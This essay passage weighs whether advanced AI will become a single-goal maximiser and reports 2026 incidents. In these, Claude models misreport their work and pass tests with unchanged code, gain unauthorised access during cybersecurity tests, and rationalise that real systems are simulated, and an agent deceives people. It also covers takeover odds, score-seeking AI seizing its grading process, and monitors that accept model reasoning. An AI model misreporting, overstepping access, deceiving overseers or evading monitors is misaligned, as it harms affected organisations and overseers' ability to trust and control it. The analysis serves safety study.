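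If, as shard theory holds, an AI's values are heuristics, then an AI that dropped all its heuristics would have nothing left to pursue. It could still plan how to reach an outcome, but it would have no reason to choose one outcome over another. So on this theory, an AI would have to combine its heuristics into one goal to become a pure goal-pursuer.

### Could a planner absorb the heuristics?

Ruthenis, who defended the general core in earlier posts, describes in *Value Formation* how this combining might happen. In this account, an agent already does fairly well by following many heuristics before training adds the kind of general planner that Ruthenis identifies with general intelligence.

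Training would keep the agent's habits and let them direct this planner, rather than simply pointing it at whatever developers reward. Much of what the agent has learned exists only as habits, which the planner can't read, so the agent would perform worse if it ignored them. The habits might determine which problems the planner works on, prevent it from considering certain plans, or overrule its decisions, as fear can in people.

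The planner could use the knowledge in the habits much better if it understood them. Ruthenis therefore expects it to study when each habit acts, imagine other situations where it would act, and work out what it tends to achieve. Suppose a waiter refills glasses, warns people about hot plates and apologises for delays, all without thinking. On reflection, the waiter might realise that these habits keep diners comfortable, and could then do something no habit covers, such as moving a table out of a draught.

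Ruthenis expects the agent to repeat this process, combining narrow aims into broader ones until a single goal remains. An agent with conflicting habits will work against itself, and deliberately consulting a long list of rules takes too much time. A single goal can also guide the agent in situations where none of its old habits apply.

The account explains why finding heuristics in today's models doesn't rule out a goal-pursuer later. But the waiter's habits also help him earn tips and keep his job. The habits don't determine which aim is the real one, and the waiter may well have all three. A planner that treated its habits as clues to one hidden purpose might invent a purpose it never had.

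It is also unclear why an agent's old motives would stop guiding its behavior. Someone who values both friendship and music can think carefully about both without merging them into a single goal. If a proposed single goal would sometimes require betraying friends, the person's concern for friends is a reason to reject it. The argument from speed is also weak, because habits are slow only when an agent consults them deliberately and are otherwise faster than planning.

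Ruthenis offers a simplified model, and no experiment has shown the whole process in a real network. The closest evidence concerns much simpler abilities. For example, Pythia added arithmetic rules as it trained, without any sign that a general algorithm was absorbing them. This is weak evidence about motives in a far more capable system, but it shows that heuristics can accumulate for a long time without being absorbed.

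Even a planner that did absorb its heuristics might still use them. *Value systematization* discusses how an agent could come to treat its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, and compares this to how Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Engineers still use Newton's equations to design bridges because they are much easier to use and accurate enough. An advanced AI might likewise follow its old rules most of the time and rely on its broader goal when they conflict.

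### Four kinds of advanced AI

People who reject the idea that advanced AI will become a pure goal-pursuer differ on what they expect instead. The table shows how four kinds of advanced AI might respond if a phone company asked them to reduce customer complaints.

| Kind of AI | What drives it | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean maximiser | One goal of its own, in every task | Reduce complaints while this helps it reach its own goal |
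| Planner with learned rules | The assigned task | Look for the causes of complaints, checking the likeliest ones first |
| Patchwork of motives | Different motives in different situations | Solve the easy problems carefully, skip the hard ones and report success |
| Score-seeker | Whatever it expects a grader to reward | Make the complaints form hard to find |

Soares's view that an AI's goal is a free parameter suggests that advanced AI will become a pure goal-pursuer, although the "sharp left turn" he predicts, in which capabilities generalise further than alignment, could also happen to an agent with messier motives. Shard theory predicts something like a patchwork of learned heuristics. A planner that uses learned rules is a compromise between the two, and most programs that play chess well already work this way.

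Forecasters disagree about whether training on a score produces an agent that wants the score. Yudkowsky thinks it doesn't, at least by default. He again cites evolution, which selected very consistently for reproduction but produced people who want other things. On this view, an AI trained for high scores would acquire some set of desires that had accompanied high scores. Others worry that a model clever enough to understand how people grade it will start aiming at the grade, because nothing else earns high grades as reliably in training.

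The four kinds can overlap. A score-seeker that sought high scores in every task and years into the future would be a clean maximiser with an unintended goal. A patchwork might include a strong motive to please graders that is active only when the model thinks someone is grading it.

### What models did in 2026

Greenblatt's account of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 fits the patchwork best. These models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and cheated on very hard tasks. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed, and the model's report described the leftover code as keeping the program compatible.

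Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking, a general tendency to try to look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. He thinks much of it, perhaps most, comes from "a kludge of motivations that perform well in training" rather than from one coherent idea of looking successful. He does not think the models had lasting goals of their own or were deliberately sabotaging the work.

When Greenblatt asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't, which supports this reading. An agent that consistently wanted to look successful would have had a reason to deny it. The models seem to have learned one way of writing reports and another way of answering direct questions. But they may also have learned that graders reward honest answers to direct questions, so the admissions don't rule out score-seeking.

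The account relies mainly on one researcher's experience with models that newer ones have since replaced. Greenblatt also gave them unusually difficult and open-ended work, and acknowledges that he couldn't always tell bad motives from lack of ability. He thought the behaviour had a 70% chance of greatly decreasing on comparable tasks within a year, and a 45% chance of almost disappearing. He expected it to persist on tasks that even experts find hard to judge. Those forecasts follow from his explanation that graders accidentally reward work that only looks good.

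Anthropic's own investigation, published in September 2026, concerned more serious behaviour. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but because of an error they did. Anthropic found that the models pursued the task recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

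The second fault was clearest in Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the task, those copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. So the model could judge the evidence better than it did while pursuing the task.

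Anthropic then reran parts of the task with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Studies of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, so it may have been making excuses for its behavior rather than honest mistakes.

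A pure goal-pursuer is supposed to reason accurately, but Mythos 5 either reasoned inaccurately or wrote as if it had. Its persistence resembles goal pursuit, but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents, and no attempts to evade oversight. This evidence fits a planner with some bad learned rules better than a pure goal-pursuer. It fits a score-seeker about as well as it fits such a planner, since completing the exercise would also have earned the highest score.

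Training seems able to weaken these faults. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always first wrote, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real system. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The improvement probably came at least partly from that training, not just from greater capability.

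In November, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings, warned that training gives models a reason to get high scores, which is different from a reason to help people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports this concern from both Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano's example came from a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent deceived people who stood in the way of its task.

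In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports that Christiano also said models can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. This makes the four kinds of AI harder to tell apart, because a clean maximiser, a score-seeker and a well-behaved planner might all act the same way in a test for different reasons.

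### Can an untidy agent cause a catastrophe?

Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and people can't stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. These are one expert's judgements. His definition doesn't require all the systems to share a goal, or any of them to have only one goal.

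Human behavior shows that an agent can be destructive without consistently pursuing one goal. In the nineteenth century, billions of passenger pigeons lived in North America. Hunters killed them for food and money, and farmers and loggers cleared the forests where they nested. The last one died in 1914, although hardly anyone had wanted the species to disappear. The pigeons died out because people had far more power than the birds and cared too little about their survival. Institutions can also do great harm while their members disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

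Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why the danger grows with capability. More capable AIs may be more likely to deceive their developers deliberately. Companies will also use them more widely, give them more access and supervise them less. And an AI that does go wrong will be better able to cause damage or escape control. The last two apply to an AI with a patchwork of motives as well as to a pure goal-pursuer.

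The same post gives very uncertain estimates of the risk if a company takes no special precautions. For AIs that make AI research three times as fast, it estimates a risk equivalent to a 0.25% chance of takeover. The estimate rises to about 5% for AIs that make research ten times as fast, and to 25% for AIs just able to do all of it without people.

Greenblatt's post describes how score-seeking might lead to a takeover even if the AI didn't originally want power. If companies begin to train AI on the results of real projects that last for months, a system could score well by hiding faults so thoroughly that nobody ever found them, and even better by controlling the process that calculates its score. People who might correct the score would then be an obstacle. The post cautions that there could be many warning signs along the way but no easy solution.

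An AI with a patchwork of motives could also cause a disaster by doing poor work. Companies plan to use AI for much of the research on making later AI safe. If that research looks good but is careless, people might trust a dangerous system because an earlier one had approved it. Greenblatt expects such sloppy work to be the biggest safety problem around the time AI can fully automate AI research. He would worry more about lasting hidden goals if models came to reason, or keep memories, in a form people can't read.

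A serious counterargument is that taking and keeping control of the world would require many steps over a long time, often in secret. An agent whose motives change with the situation might lose interest, or help the people it was supposed to be deceiving. One model in Anthropic's assessment stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the system was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode, the model carried on in most cases.

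Suppose a takeover requires 50 separate decisions. An agent with a 95% chance of sticking to the plan at each one would complete it only about 8% of the time, while an agent with a 99.9% chance would complete it about 95% of the time. A stable goal could therefore make an agent much more likely to carry out a planned takeover, so evidence that AI systems lack stable goals is somewhat reassuring.

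But an agent can stay on course without a lasting goal, as the growth in time horizons shows. A written plan can remind it what it was doing, and a person who wants power can supply the goal. Many copies might also make separate attempts. If each attempt had an 8% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have about a 57% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, because a failed one might alert people, or the copies might all hesitate at the same point. The lack of a stable goal makes some catastrophes less likely but offers little protection against those that need no plan.

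It may also make failures harder to foresee. Even without knowing a clean maximiser's goal, we could predict that it would usually try to avoid being shut down and to gain resources. We could predict less about an AI whose heuristics were neither ideal nor human. Yudkowsky's claim that such an AI's thoughts would be utterly alien seems too strong for models that learned from human writing, and the excuses Greenblatt describes are easy to recognise. But those excuses may have different causes in models than in people, so we can't assume that what works on people will work on models.

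Developers increasingly use AI systems to check one another, and the checkers may have the same weaknesses. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers often accepted other models' exaggerated reports, even when he told them to be critical. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack, so it helps to combine checks that don't all depend on trusting what the model writes.
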